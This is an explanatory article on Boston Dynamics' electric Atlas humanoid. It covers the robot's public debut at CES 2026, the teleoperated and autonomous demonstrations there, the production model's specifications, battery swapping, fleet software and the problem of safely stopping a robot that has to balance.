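# Boston Dynamics' Electric Atlas at CES 2026: The Public Demonstration, the Robot and the Plan to Put It in Car Factories

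## Atlas and Boston Dynamics before 2026

Atlas is a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, a company in Waltham, Massachusetts, that the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group controls. From 2013 to 2024, Atlas was a hydraulic research robot that became famous through videos of its jumps and dances. In April 2024, the company replaced it with an electric prototype. In January 2026, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, the prototype walked across a stage and the company unveiled a second electric model, this one for sale. Hyundai wants to use that model in its car factories.

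### Why a car factory would want a humanoid

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is meant for places designed for people. ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines it more loosely in its draft robotics vocabulary as a robot with body, head and limbs, "looking and moving like a human". The typical factory robot is a single large arm, fixed to the floor, that repeats one motion while the line brings each car to it. Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, has more than 1,000 industrial robots and nearly 1,500 employees, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). The employees are there largely because so much of the remaining work varies.

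Alberto Rodriguez, who left a faculty post at MIT and now directs the Atlas behaviour team at Boston Dynamics, says the variation comes from the range of cars and parts a plant handles. A modern plant makes about 1,000 cars a day, and one line may assemble five to ten models, each with thousands of parts and a range of trims and colours. The rest of the plant has to deliver the right part to the right place at the right time. Engineers could already automate many of these jobs with a special gripper and fixtures for each, he says, but doing so would cost more than it saved.

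Boston Dynamics chose to start with parts sequencing. The company explains that suppliers ship each variant of a part in its own container, and a person re-sorts the parts onto a cart in the order the line will need them. Aya Durbin, who leads product strategy for Atlas, told an industry forum that humanoids are for flexible work like this and should leave alone what factories have already automated, Tech Briefs (2026) reported. The long-term goal is much harder. Rodriguez gives the example of a worker who picks a bolt out of a bowl, fits it to a driver and screws it into the underside of a car's roof, perhaps while bracing with the other hand. He thinks the hardware can do this, but he does not yet have a good way to reach the 99.7% reliability that he says factory lines expect.

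This argument supports flexible hands and software, but not necessarily legs. Durbin is certain that many of the sites she has visited do not need legged robots, but she argues that a single body able to go wherever a person goes saves the company from designing a new robot for every job. Rodriguez adds that legs allow a slimmer body and quicker turns than wheels do, and that keeping a robot upright, once very difficult, is now fairly easy. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to certify that a robot that must balance to stay standing is safe around people.

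Humanoids also had less endurance. In 2024 Stretch, the company's wheeled warehouse robot, could work for up to 16 hours on a charge, more than four times as long as the humanoids of the time, according to Axios' *When a humanoid isn't the best robot for the job* (2024). A simpler machine will probably do better at any one repetitive task. Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, more or less agreed in an April 2024 interview, IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas*, saying he did not think many single repetitive tasks would justify so complex a robot. A humanoid is worthwhile only if it can switch between many jobs, and he said that nobody had yet proved that level of generality.

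### Five terms

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, usually one powered joint. Nodding the head is one, and shaking it is another. ISO advises against using the term this way, because in mechanics a body in space has at most six degrees of freedom, but robot makers count joints anyway. Each one adds to the cost of the robot. Engineers at Boston Dynamics argued over whether the newest Atlas needed to nod at all, and kept the movement because the robot had to see its own feet and look up at high shelves.

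The nod required an extra actuator, the unit of motor, gears and electronics that moves a joint.

Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot in real time. Atlas's operator wears virtual-reality gear to do this. A reporting team for CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* watched one of the company's scientists use this gear to guide the robot through stacking cups and tying a knot. An autonomous robot performs its task without a person steering its movements. The two can look identical on film, so a viewer who sees a humanoid fold a shirt learns very little about its autonomy unless the maker discloses how it was controlled.

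A policy is the trained program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements, much as a practised cyclist steers to stay upright without thinking about the physics. Until a few years ago, Rodriguez explains, engineers wrote a long chain of programs by hand. The first ones turned camera pixels into lines and points, then into objects, then into a map. Later ones chose an action, broke it into steps and reaches, plotted a path for the limbs and finally set the electric current for each motor. Such systems could do complex things, but changing one program disrupted the others, and every new site needed expert engineers again. A policy replaces most of the chain with one neural network, which learns from recordings of people doing the task or by trial and error in simulation.

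### The hydraulic robot, 2013 to 2024

DARPA, the US military's research agency, commissioned the first Atlas from Boston Dynamics for a competition called the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which it hoped would speed up work on robots that could help after disasters. Boston Dynamics had already built PETMAN, a humanoid for testing protective clothing. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, wanted to prove that robots could cope in environments engineered for people, where they would have to open doors and climb stairs. Boston Dynamics now makes much the same argument for robots in factories.

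The robot stood six feet two inches tall (1.88 metres) and weighed 330 pounds (150 kilograms), with 28 hydraulic joints and two interchangeable sets of hands, according to DARPA's announcement that July (DARPA, 2013). It could do very little on its own, and the agency described it as "essentially a physical shell" for the work of seven teams. These teams had won an earlier round in simulation, and each received the use of one robot and had until December to write software for it. A tether connected the robot to an outside power supply and to the computer a human operator used to give commands, according to DARPA's *Atlas Robot Debuts*. For the finals in June 2015 Boston Dynamics moved the power supply on board, made communication wireless and strengthened the limbs.

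Spectators could attend the December 2013 trials at a speedway in Florida, so Atlas robots had already performed in public twelve years before CES 2026. The "first public demonstration" in January 2026 was a first only for the electric robot.

After the competition, most people came to know Atlas through the company's videos. One from February 2016 showed the robot lifting boxes and getting up by itself after a fall. Ackerman (2016), the robotics writer at IEEE Spectrum, was impressed, but he noticed the layers of mats on the floor, said that one video reveals little about robustness, and wanted to know what was happening behind the scenes while the robot stacked the shelves. His caution also applies to the later, much more popular videos of Atlas running parkour-style obstacle courses, dancing and doing flips, because a video of a successful flip doesn't show how many attempts failed.

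Still, the films record real progress in movement. Playter said in 2024 that the research years had taught the company how to make a robot balance, move dynamically and keep moving while it held something. When the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited in 2021, Atlas could run, jump and stay upright after a push, but it was bulky and stiff, and The Robot Report notes that it could not yet do fine manipulation. A robot in a car plant needs to handle objects well, so the skills that made Atlas famous were only part of what a product would need.

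### The change to electric power

Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in mid-April 2024 and introduced the electric one within days. Drives & Controls observed that the farewell video included a number of old accidents, several with hydraulic fluid gushing out of the robot. In the electric Atlas's video, which CBS News (2024) covered on April 17, the robot lay on a mat, bent its limbs in ways no person could, and stood up.

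In a hydraulic robot, a pump drives fluid against pistons that move the limbs. An electric motor turns the part directly, according to VentureBeat's report on the change. For years hydraulics looked like the better way to produce explosive movement in a human-sized machine. A laboratory could put up with the mess, but a customer with a production line would be less tolerant. In a video that Oitzman (2025) reviewed in *Behind the scenes*, Scott Kuindersma, the company's head of robotics research, recalled that the old lab always had "a thin coat of oil" on it.

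The news site New Atlas pointed out that electric joint motors are lighter and more compact than hydraulics and cannot leak. In its history of the robot, Boston Dynamics (2026) says it switched to electric motors to reduce complexity and noise and improve energy efficiency. South China Morning Post's *Top US-based humanoid robotics firm pivots to China-dominated all-electric tech race* adds lower operating costs and fewer breakdowns. These advantages matter far more when a robot has to work every shift than when it is filmed for a demonstration.

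Electric motors had been thought too weak, but Playter says that while developing Spot, the company's four-legged robot, the engineers found they could build light ones with "sufficient" responsiveness and strength. By 2024 he was claiming, based on the company's own comparisons, that the electric Atlas was stronger than the hydraulic one, and stronger at most of its joints than an elite athlete.

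The electric design also let the joints turn further. Kuindersma told CBS News that no wires cross the prototype's rotating parts, so a joint can keep turning in one direction, and the robot can reverse course by swivelling its upper body instead of stepping round. This also removes a common fault, because wires that bend with every movement eventually break.

One advantage of hydraulics was that fluid under pressure helps to hold a joint stiff, whereas electric motors have to keep making small corrections to stay in position. Oitzman, a controls engineer by background, could see this in footage from March 2025, where the robot's spine reacted to the forces coming through its arms as it put heavy car parts in place. Control software can manage this problem, and it is probably worth accepting to avoid hydraulic leaks.

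Boston Dynamics intended the electric Atlas to be a product from the start. In the April 2024 announcement, it named Hyundai as the first partner with which it would test uses for the robot "over the next few years". The company says that the prototype was moving irregular parts autonomously before the end of 2024, using a trained vision system to find them, and that the team focused on parts sequencing in 2025.

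### The owners, and the robots already for sale

Boston Dynamics came out of MIT's Leg Lab in the early 1990s and has changed hands repeatedly since, which has led people to wonder whether it was a business or "a research shop with cool YouTube videos" (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). Google owned it from 2013 to 2017, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank owned it from 2017 to 2021 (Robotics Center, 2026). Hyundai agreed to buy control in December 2020 and completed the purchase on June 21, 2021. It took 80% and left SoftBank with 20%, in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion (Hyundai, 2021). *Hyundai eyes smart mobility with Boston Dynamics acquisition* (Kim, 2021) reported a price of $880 million for the 80% stake. In June 2026 Hyundai moved to buy SoftBank's remaining 9.65%, according to *Hyundai Completes Acquisition of Boston Dynamics* (Miller, 2026).

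Unlike Boston Dynamics' earlier owners, Hyundai runs car factories, and it can supply the test site, parts and first orders for Atlas. This helps the engineers a great deal, but an order from Hyundai is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated company would be.

Boston Dynamics sells its other robots, Spot and Stretch, to outside customers. Spot walks on four legs and mostly does industrial inspections, though police and other first responders also use it. Axios reported that about 1,500 Spots were in use in April 2024, doing around 200,000 industrial inspections a quarter. Stretch unloads trailers and moves boxes of up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms) in warehouses. The logistics company DHL has signed on for more than 1,000 additional units, according to Boston Dynamics' *Our robotic future*.

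Playter has said that Spot was "a technology looking for a product" and that the company needed time to discover that customers would pay to use it for inspection, whereas Stretch had a clear market from the beginning. He wanted Atlas's uses to be settled, as Stretch's had been, before the company built it in large numbers, although he expected Atlas to do far more than one job.

Boston Dynamics reported more than 500 robots deployed and around $130 million in revenue for 2025 across Spot and Stretch, according to Crowe (2026) in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*. That is under $260,000 a robot if hardware sales were the only income, which they almost certainly were not. The business was small compared with Hyundai's plan, announced at CES, to deploy tens of thousands of Boston Dynamics robots in its own plants (Boston Dynamics, 2026).

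The older products also suggest how long Atlas may take to mature. Rodriguez divides the life of such a robot into three phases. In the first, the hardware breaks too often for the robot to stay long with customers. In the second, the hardware holds up, customers show the makers which of their assumptions were wrong, and the software changes quickly. The third begins with thousands of robots in the field, when rare faults turn up often enough for engineers to find and fix them. A fix sometimes means changing a supplier and waiting months to learn whether it helped. Rodriguez said Spot had reached the third phase, and he placed every humanoid, including Atlas, in the first.

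## The stage demonstration of January 5, 2026

Hyundai scheduled a 45-minute press event for 1 p.m. at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center in Las Vegas. Two weeks earlier, Hyundai Motor Group (2025) had promised a live stream and the public debut of Boston Dynamics' "new" Atlas. The exhibition halls opened the day after the event.

The event took place in a hotel ballroom and featured robots instead of cars. A group of Spots opened it by dancing in unison to "Go" by the K-pop boy band CORTIS, according to a caption in The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Showcases 'AI Robotics' at CES* (2026). Zachary Jackowski, the general manager for Atlas at Boston Dynamics, presented the humanoid with Aya Durbin. *CES 2026 Robotics Highlight* (2026), by the robot retailer RobotShop, quotes him as saying it was time to "officially take Atlas out of the lab". He brought the robot on with the words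 "For the first time ever in public, please welcome Atlas to the stage".

Atlas began on the floor. Lance Ulanoff wrote in TechRadar's *CES 2026 robots were wild, silly, and sometimes disappointing* (2026) that it lay flat in a position he would have struggled to get up from, and that it rose by moving its joints in ways no person could. Samaa TV (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics described this odd-looking method as deliberate and efficient, since the robot does not need to copy how people stand up.

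Atlas then walked around the stage for several minutes, sometimes waving to the crowd and swivelling its head "like an owl", according to Newsday (2026). Crowe says it stood, walked, waved, spun round, bent, waved again and left, in that order. Ulanoff also remembered some dancing and a few bodybuilder poses.

Accounts differ slightly on what happened next. Crowe wrote that the robot left and the company later revealed the blue production model from behind a curtain. Newsday reported that the demonstration ended with the prototype swinging its arms theatrically towards the new model. A Hyundai photograph shows both robots on stage, so the prototype probably either stayed for the unveiling or came back for it. Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics, attended the event. Crowe took this as a sign of how much it mattered to the company, because Raibert does not usually go to CES.

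### The pilot and the two robots

An engineer steered the robot from nearby. Newsday and Crowe reported this, but many others, including TechRadar and Samaa TV, left it out. In its press release, Boston Dynamics (2026) identified the robot on stage as the prototype and did not mention the engineer. Jackowski, however, told reporters that the engineer was there for the demonstration and that Atlas will move around on its own in real use.

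The two robots were also easy to confuse. Both are electric, both are called Atlas, and they appeared within minutes of each other at an event where the main news was that Atlas had become a product. The robot that walked was the research prototype from April 2024. The production model stood still. Newsday calls it a static model, and no account from that day describes it moving.

The prototype also seems to have performed the demonstrations during the rest of the week. In its guide to the exhibition, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) credits them to the prototype and describes the production version only as on display. After the show, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) again named the prototype as the robot that had performed. Going by the published accounts, nobody at CES saw the production Atlas walk.

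A working unit of the new robot may still have existed, since Jackowski told the audience that Boston Dynamics had already started making it. The engineers had had nearly two years to find the prototype's faults, which was probably reason enough to use it in the live demonstration and leave the new machine standing still.

### What "first" covers

Jackowski's "first time ever in public" leaves out the hydraulic robots, which spectators had watched at the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials in 2013 and finals in June 2015. Six teams used an Atlas at the finals, held on a fairground in Pomona, California, and thousands of people came to watch, according to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

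Those robots fell a lot. DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) describes robot after robot teetering and falling as spectators groaned, and a reporter asking later that day whether MIT's robot, an Atlas, was okay. Another Atlas, which the Institute for Human & Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida had named Running Man, fell twice on the first day. On the second day it completed all eight tasks and won $1 million for second place.

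An Atlas had done more varied work in public in 2015 than the electric one did on stage in 2026. The 2015 course included opening a door, turning a valve and cutting through a wall with a power tool, and each robot had up to an hour to complete it. Those robots had human operators too. Running Man's team directed it from a garage, out of earshot of the crowd.

The progress since 2015 is easiest to see in how Atlas got to its feet at CES, where Boston Dynamics chose to start with the robot on the floor. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP was the only robot that tried to get up by itself after a fall, and it succeeded with a mix of remote commands and its own programming. Officials and team members lifted the other fallen robots, and the team lost ten minutes each time.

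The claim holds up for the electric Atlas. Until that Monday the company had guarded the prototype closely and released only carefully edited videos of it, according to TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026). Television crews had filmed Atlas at work, but that differs from a demonstration before a live audience, with no chance of a second take. Hyundai also acknowledged the earlier history by displaying a hydraulic Atlas from 2016 at its booth.

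### What a remotely steered walk can show

A person cannot keep a two-legged robot upright by hand because the corrections come too fast and involve too many joints at once. A pilot normally tells the robot where to go, and onboard software works out where to put each foot and how to shift the weight. Gestures can work in a similar way. IHMC's team had programmed a few showy behaviours into Running Man beforehand, and after its second run the operators triggered one to make it walk in a triumphant circle. Neither Newsday nor Crowe describes the controls that the engineer used in Las Vegas, but the engineer and the software probably divided the work in much the same way.

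If so, the walk is good evidence about balance and smooth control, because the robot's own software had to supply both. It is also evidence about the hardware, but a few minutes is a very short test for a machine that has to work whole shifts.

One clean live run is some evidence that a robot is reliable, but not much. Suppose that one robot falls in half of its attempts and another falls once in a hundred. A film crew can get a perfect take of either within a few tries, so an edited video hardly helps to tell them apart. A live audience sees a single attempt, which the better robot has a 99% chance of completing and the worse one 50%. A success should therefore only about double the odds that the audience is watching the better robot.

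The decision to go live is probably stronger evidence than the walk itself. Boston Dynamics knew how often the prototype fell in rehearsal, and it still put the robot in front of reporters and Hyundai's executives during a live stream. Newsday notes that robot makers rarely take that risk, partly because fumbles attract unwanted attention. One of Russia's first humanoids had fallen on its face in public two months earlier.

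The walk could not show whether Atlas understands its surroundings, because the pilot could see the stage and decide where the robot should go and when it should stop. The prototype may also have been using its own cameras, but the audience could not tell. The walk didn't show whether Atlas can do work either, since the robot didn't pick anything up. A factory would be paying for both abilities, and the audience had only Jackowski's assurance that Atlas will manage them without a pilot.

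### The autonomous demonstration at the booth

Boston Dynamics offered some support for that assurance the next day. At Hyundai's booth, the prototype picked up roof mouldings, the long strips that run along the top of a car, and placed them one at a time in the slots of a multi-tier rack. The Investor (2026), a South Korean business site, described it as the first time Atlas had performed an autonomous production task live in public. Engineers had spent several days training the policy on new recordings of the task.

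Durbin called it "a live experiment". Engineers wearing teleoperation gear stood nearby, ready to take over if the robot made a mistake, and she said any corrections would be used to train it. The event was much less theatrical than the one in the ballroom, and more informative, because the robot had to find each part, grasp it and place it correctly without a person steering its arms.

The demonstration was still a fairly easy test. Dipam Patel, a doctoral student in computer science at Purdue University, suggests asking whether a robot is facing a new environment or repeating a task in the place where it learned it. He gave this as general advice on robot demonstrations in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* in June 2026. The booth demonstration looks like repetition. Hyundai says it included the same parts-sequencing exercise that Atlas had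 already tried at the Georgia plant, and the team had days to prepare the robot for it.

The Investor gives no figures for how many mouldings Atlas placed, how long each one took or how often an engineer stepped in. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure of a robot is large-scale, quantitative testing in real environments. To be 95% confident that a robot meets the 99.7% reliability that Rodriguez says factory lines expect, an engineer would have to watch it do about 1,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Boston Dynamics could in principle have recorded that many tasks at its booth over a few days, but it would have had to keep the tally and publish it.

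Crowe reported that Boston Dynamics was running both autonomous and teleoperated demonstrations at the booth all week. Hyundai's guide lists torso rotation, balance and dynamic movement as well as the sorting, but it doesn't specify which of these were teleoperated. Hyundai also held hourly technical sessions on its robots, where visitors could ask questions.

### Reception and the award

Robotics journalists liked the demonstration to varying degrees. Crowe called it "low-key" but a fitting start to the show, and thought the partnership with Google DeepMind, announced at the same event, was more important. Newsday judged the walk fluid and apparently flawless, but added that many experts still expect a long wait before humanoids that can do many different tasks become established in workplaces or homes. Alex Panas, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey who had helped lead a robotics panel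 at CES earlier that day, said some uses may call for a human shape and others may not.

Ulanoff was the most impressed. He had seen the hydraulic Atlas at the DARPA competition, where he found the robots huge, awkward and a little scary. At CES, a Boston Dynamics executive reminded him that the old machine "couldn't do anything". He had also spent the week watching other companies' robots struggle. LG's CLOiD very slowly put a towel in a washing machine. SwitchBot's Onero H1 tried to shut a washing machine with a garment hanging out of it and did not detect that the door hadn't closed. After seeing them, he thought Atlas might be the best humanoid of all.

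Some of his praise goes beyond what the stage walk showed. He says Atlas has a better sense of its surroundings than most of the robots at the show, and he may be right, since he also mentions demonstrations of factory work. But he criticizes several rivals for seeming to depend on a hidden operator without mentioning that Atlas had a hidden operator on Monday.

Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, thinks people are naturally generous in this way. He told Ars Technica that when a humanoid robot dances, viewers assume it can do whatever else a person who dances could do, and he accused many startups of exploiting this to raise money. He wasn't talking about Atlas in particular, and he co-founded Agility Robotics, which makes a competing humanoid. Still, a robot that waves and strikes poses encourages the same mistake.

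A panel of more than 40 journalists and experts from CNET Group, a publisher of technology news, also named Atlas the best robot in the 2026 Best of CES awards, calling it "hands-down the best of the humanoid bunch", as quoted in Hyundai Motor Group's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Named 'Best Robot' in Best of CES™ 2026 Awards* (2026). CNET Group works on the awards with the trade association that runs CES, and in 2026 they had 22 categories and one overall winner, according to Consumer Technology Association's *2026 Best of CES Winners, Awarded by CNET Group* (2026).

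The judges praised two different machines. They admired the prototype's natural walk, which they had seen, and the production model's sleek design and readiness for work, which they could only have learned about from the announcements. They wrote that the new robot was ready to go into Hyundai's factories "from this year", but Boston Dynamics planned to send its 2026 robots to a Hyundai training centre and to Google DeepMind. Hyundai did not expect Atlas to start sequencing parts at the Georgia plant until 2028.

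## The production robot

The sales sheet for the blue robot that stood still on stage in Las Vegas, Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), is dated December 23. It lists a height of 1.9 metres, a weight of 90 kilograms, 56 degrees of freedom and a reach of 2.3 metres. The prototype that walked in the demonstration is about 15 centimetres shorter. Many websites have mixed up the two sets of figures, which is easy to do because the robots share a name and, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*, a weight.

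| | Prototype Atlas | Production Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Height | about 1.75 m | 1.9 m |
| Weight | 90 kg | 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 50 | 56 |
| Fingers on each hand | 3 | 4 |
| Touch sensors | fingers | fingers and palm |

The figures for the new robot come from Boston Dynamics, which published them before the design was final. James Kuzio, who runs the computing and sensing team, said in a company webinar in March 2026 that the head was in its fifth version and would certainly go through a sixth and a seventh before the product shipped.

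The extra height is meant to help the robot reach high shelves. Aya Durbin told Heater (2026), in *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas*, that she didn't want a customer to move the robot to a new warehouse job and then find that it couldn't reach the top shelf or the back of a pallet. She conceded that many tasks don't need a robot that tall.

The hands changed too. Scott Kuindersma told CBS News that each of the prototype's three digits can swing into a different position. Two of them can close on a small object from opposite sides, or the whole hand can open wide for a large one. The production model has a new four-fingered hand, according to Crowe. The fourth finger and a palm that senses touch should give a steadier grip on awkward parts, though they also add small mechanisms that can break.

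### Dust, water and heat

Atlas has an IP67 rating under an international standard for enclosures. The 6 means that no dust gets in, and the 7 means that the machine can withstand half an hour under up to a metre of water. Boston Dynamics says customers can therefore spray the robot or wipe it down. However, a jet pushes water against the seals, and the standard tests jets separately, so a machine that passes the immersion test can still fail when sprayed with a hose.

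Kuzio said that making a powerful computer waterproof was "a really tough challenge" and that his team was still working on it. The rating is probably a goal for the finished robot, and early units may not all meet it.

The temperature range is -20 to 40 °C, and the upper end is difficult because Atlas has only one fan, in its head. The motors lose their heat through metal fins on the outside of the arms and legs, with air flowing behind the padding. Fins shed heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter they are than the air. If the fins can safely reach 80 °C, for example, they shed about a third less heat in 40 °C air than in 20 °C air, because the temperature difference falls from 60 to 40 degrees. The hardware team had to check every motor against every behaviour and temperature the robot might meet. Cooling the limbs without fans makes the robot quieter and reduces the number of parts.

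### How much it can lift

The Boston Dynamics press release mentioned only one load, 50 kilograms. The sheet lists this as the "instant" capacity, along with lower capacities of 30 kilograms sustained and 20 kilograms in one hand.

Heat explains much of the gap between the first two. An electric motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. Ignoring the weight of the arms, a 50-kilogram load therefore produces about 2.8 times as much heat as a 30-kilogram one (50/30 squared). A motor can absorb that heat briefly, but the fins could not remove it continuously.

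The sustained limit of 30 kilograms matters most for work over a shift. Durbin has in mind plastic totes of 50 to 60 pounds (23 to 27 kilograms), which fall just within that limit. Workers are supposed to move these with a lift assist, a powered device that takes the weight, but she says nobody bothers. The one-handed limit applies when the other hand is busy, for instance steadying a rack.

A buyer would still need to ask how far in front of its shoulders Atlas can hold a load. At 25 centimetres, a 30-kilogram load exerts a turning force of about 74 newton-metres on the shoulder, and at 50 centimetres it exerts twice that. The sheet gives neither a distance nor a number of lifts per hour, so a buyer can't tell from it whether Atlas could repeatedly put a full tote at the back of a deep shelf.

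### Joints that keep turning

The production model keeps the prototype's joints that can rotate without limit, and Boston Dynamics' product page, *Atlas*, lists their range of motion as "continuous". A wire running through such a joint would twist up as the joint kept turning, so power and signals have to cross it another way. Engineers often use a slip ring, in which a fixed contact slides along a rotating metal ring, but Atlas may use something else.

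Atlas's forearm sits to one side of the upper arm, so it can swing past it instead of stopping against it as a human forearm does. The lower leg is offset from the thigh in the same way. This makes the robot wider, and the designers knew that the legs in particular would look strange to people expecting a human shape. The offset also helps with safety, as the team wanted a gap of at least an inch (2.5 centimetres) wherever a closing joint might trap somebody's hand.

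"Continuous" describes each joint by itself. The designers compare an arm's full range to making a snow angel, where the arms eventually hit the head at one end and the hips at the other. Atlas's arms can do the same, so its software has to move the head or hips out of the way.

### Two motors for the whole body

Alberto Rodriguez told Koetsier, in the interview *Boston Dynamics*, that the new Atlas is almost ten times less complex than the last one, with far fewer parts overall and far fewer unique parts, but he gave no count. The number of joints went up, so the reduction comes from reusing the same parts.

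The new robot uses two types of actuator, whereas the older robots had different actuators in different places. The company says the new actuators perform two to five times better than anything it could buy, depending on the measure. They are compact enough that the same unit can drive a hip or an ankle, and most of the remaining structure is simple pieces that connect the actuators. The left and right arms are identical, and so are the legs.

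The hardware team said each robot has roughly ten actuators of one type and 13 of the other. If those 23 drive nearly all of the body, more than half of the 56 degrees of freedom must be in the hands and neck. A high total is therefore better evidence of dexterous hands than of how well a robot walks or lifts.

Repeating the same actuators across the robot helps with reliability, since engineers find rare faults by building many copies of a part and watching them fail. A batch of 40 robots would contain more than 900 of these actuators. But a flaw in one type affects joints all over the robot. Changes are also awkward, since the designers said that lengthening an actuator a little adds four times as much to the robot's height.

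It also simplifies repairs. Boston Dynamics says a technician can replace any limb on site in under five minutes, and it plans to train and certify customers' staff to do so. The five minutes presumably exclude finding the fault and fetching the spare. The same spare arm fits either side, and the workshop can later repair the damaged one from a stock of two motor types. Quick repairs also let the engineers build a lighter robot, because Atlas doesn't have to survive every fall undamaged. Kuzio said that robots fall "all the time" in the lab, and that a head might drop from two metres onto the edge of a table.

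The Robot Report noted in 2025 that Boston Dynamics was building its own actuators for the prototype. Hyundai Mobis, the group's car-parts company, will supply them for the production model and help develop later versions. Zachary Jackowski says the engineers designed every component to suit the car industry's supply chains. This could matter more than any single specification, because a thousand robots a year would need about 23,000 actuators, which is a large order for a robotics laboratory but fairly ordinary for a parts maker that supplies car factories.

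### How long the battery keeps it working

Atlas runs for four hours on a charge, or two hours with heavy lifting. It then walks to a charging station and changes its own batteries in three minutes. The used batteries take an hour and a half to recharge.

If a set of charged batteries is always ready, the robot works for 240 of every 243 minutes in normal use (98.8% of the time) and 120 of every 123 minutes with heavy lifting (97.6%).

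That calculation treats the battery as a single pack, but Atlas carries two, so that one can power the robot while it changes the other. This avoids a restart but doesn't add working time, because the robot's hands are busy with the swap. The result of the calculation depends on whether the three minutes cover both packs or only one. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas can swap "its own batteries", in the plural, in less than three minutes, so that time probably covers both.

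| | Normal use | Heavy lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Both packs changed in 3 minutes | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 3 minutes for each pack | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| No swap, robot waits 1.5 hours to recharge | 72.7% | 57.1% |

Swapping batteries is far better than waiting for the robot to charge. The engineers considered a built-in battery with fast charging, but a whole fleet charging quickly would draw too much power. Hyundai also wants to use the robots in general assembly one day, where the line rarely stops.

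The number of chargers matters more than the length of the swap. Each robot needs two spare packs, and if both charge at once they are ready after 90 minutes, well before the robot needs them. Charging them one at a time takes three hours, which is still soon enough in normal use. With heavy lifting, the robot would run out of power after two hours and stand idle for another, so it would work about 66% of the time.

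These figures leave out breakdowns and the walk to the station. Walking a minute each way lowers the best case to 98.0%, and breakdowns will probably cause far more downtime than batteries at first. Robert Playter told CBS News that building reliable machines takes time. A plant that makes 1,000 cars in 24 hours finishes one every 86 seconds, so it finishes about two cars during even a three-minute pause. To cover the pause, somebody has to prepare a few carts of parts in advance or send a second robot.

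### Orbit, the fleet software

Orbit, the software Boston Dynamics' customers already use to manage Spot and Stretch, would send a second robot. A supervisor can use it to assign work, monitor the robots remotely and check their performance. It also connects the robots to the programs that run a factory or warehouse. In a car plant, the manufacturing execution system tracks which car is coming down the line and which parts it needs. Orbit can pass that information to Atlas, which can use a barcode or radio-tag reader to confirm that it has picked the right part.

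Rodriguez says such connections account for much of the cost of bringing new technology into a factory. In his example, Spot customers mark the points that need inspection instead of programming each robot, and the software decides which one to send. Durbin's team is now dealing with similar details for Atlas, such as an empty container or a part with no barcode.

An operator can also take over from Orbit and steer Atlas with a tablet or a virtual-reality headset. Boston Dynamics says that once one robot has learned a task, the whole fleet can do it, and that customers will be able to adapt Atlas to their own work in less than a day. At CES its engineers needed several days to prepare the prototype for one sorting task, so the one-day claim probably applies to small changes or depends on software that does not exist yet.

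### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Most factory robots work behind a fence. If someone opens the gate, the power goes off and brakes on the joints hold the arm in place. Atlas is supposed to work without a fence, and the sheet lists "fenceless guarding" and "human detection" as its safety system.

In a Boston Dynamics webinar on July 22, 2026, Mario Bollini, the director of human-robot interaction, described how Atlas will respond to people nearby. When a person comes within two metres, Atlas will turn its head towards them, blink a light and probably pause. Within one metre, it will make itself safer by slowly lowering its body, putting down its load or standing still, depending on what it was doing. Bollini calls these distances deliberately conservative and expects to relax them later. The robot also has padding, and handles on its back so that people can move it safely when it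 is switched off.

Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) distinguishes "cooperatively safe" robots, which can share a space with people without touching the same things, from "collaboratively safe" robots, which can handle an object together with a person. Atlas is meant to be cooperatively safe. In May 2025 Melonee Wise, then the product chief at the rival Agility Robotics, said that no humanoid had achieved even that.

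A balancing robot needs its motors to stand, so cutting the power, a long-established safety measure in factories, makes the 90-kilogram machine fall. Michele Silva, a safety engineer quoted in Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, warned that a humanoid stopped this way "can fall over and crush you".

Agility Robotics learned this from its own robot, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version whose safety controller was outside the robot, so Digit fell whenever it lost contact with the controller. Agility then put a separate safety computer on board and added a controlled stop, which brings the robot to rest before the power goes off, but still kept Digit behind barriers.

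Bollini's plan follows similar reasoning. A robot that has lowered itself to the floor cannot fall any further, and this is the best solution so far. But a robot standing still is safe only as long as its balance software and motors keep working. Atlas may not have time to do more than stand still, since a person walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses from the two-metre boundary to the one-metre boundary in about 0.7 seconds. Two metres is also barely more than the robot's height, so if Atlas toppled stiffly with its arms stretched out, its hands could land beyond the two-metre boundary.

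Two batteries should make a sudden loss of power less likely, although the company presents them mainly as a way to keep the robot working. They would not help with a fault in the software or a leg.

The robot also has to detect the person. Atlas has cameras all round its head, but the handles on its back block part of the view, and the designers are relying on the robot to look around them. If people approach each robot 200 times a day and it misses one approach in 10,000, a single robot would miss someone once every 50 days, and a fleet of 1,000 would do so 20 times a day. Most of those misses would be harmless, but a factory's safety team would want to know the real rate, and Boston Dynamics will need far more evidence than a demonstration can supply to establish it. Bollini says the company set up a team early on to build a detection system that an outside body could certify.

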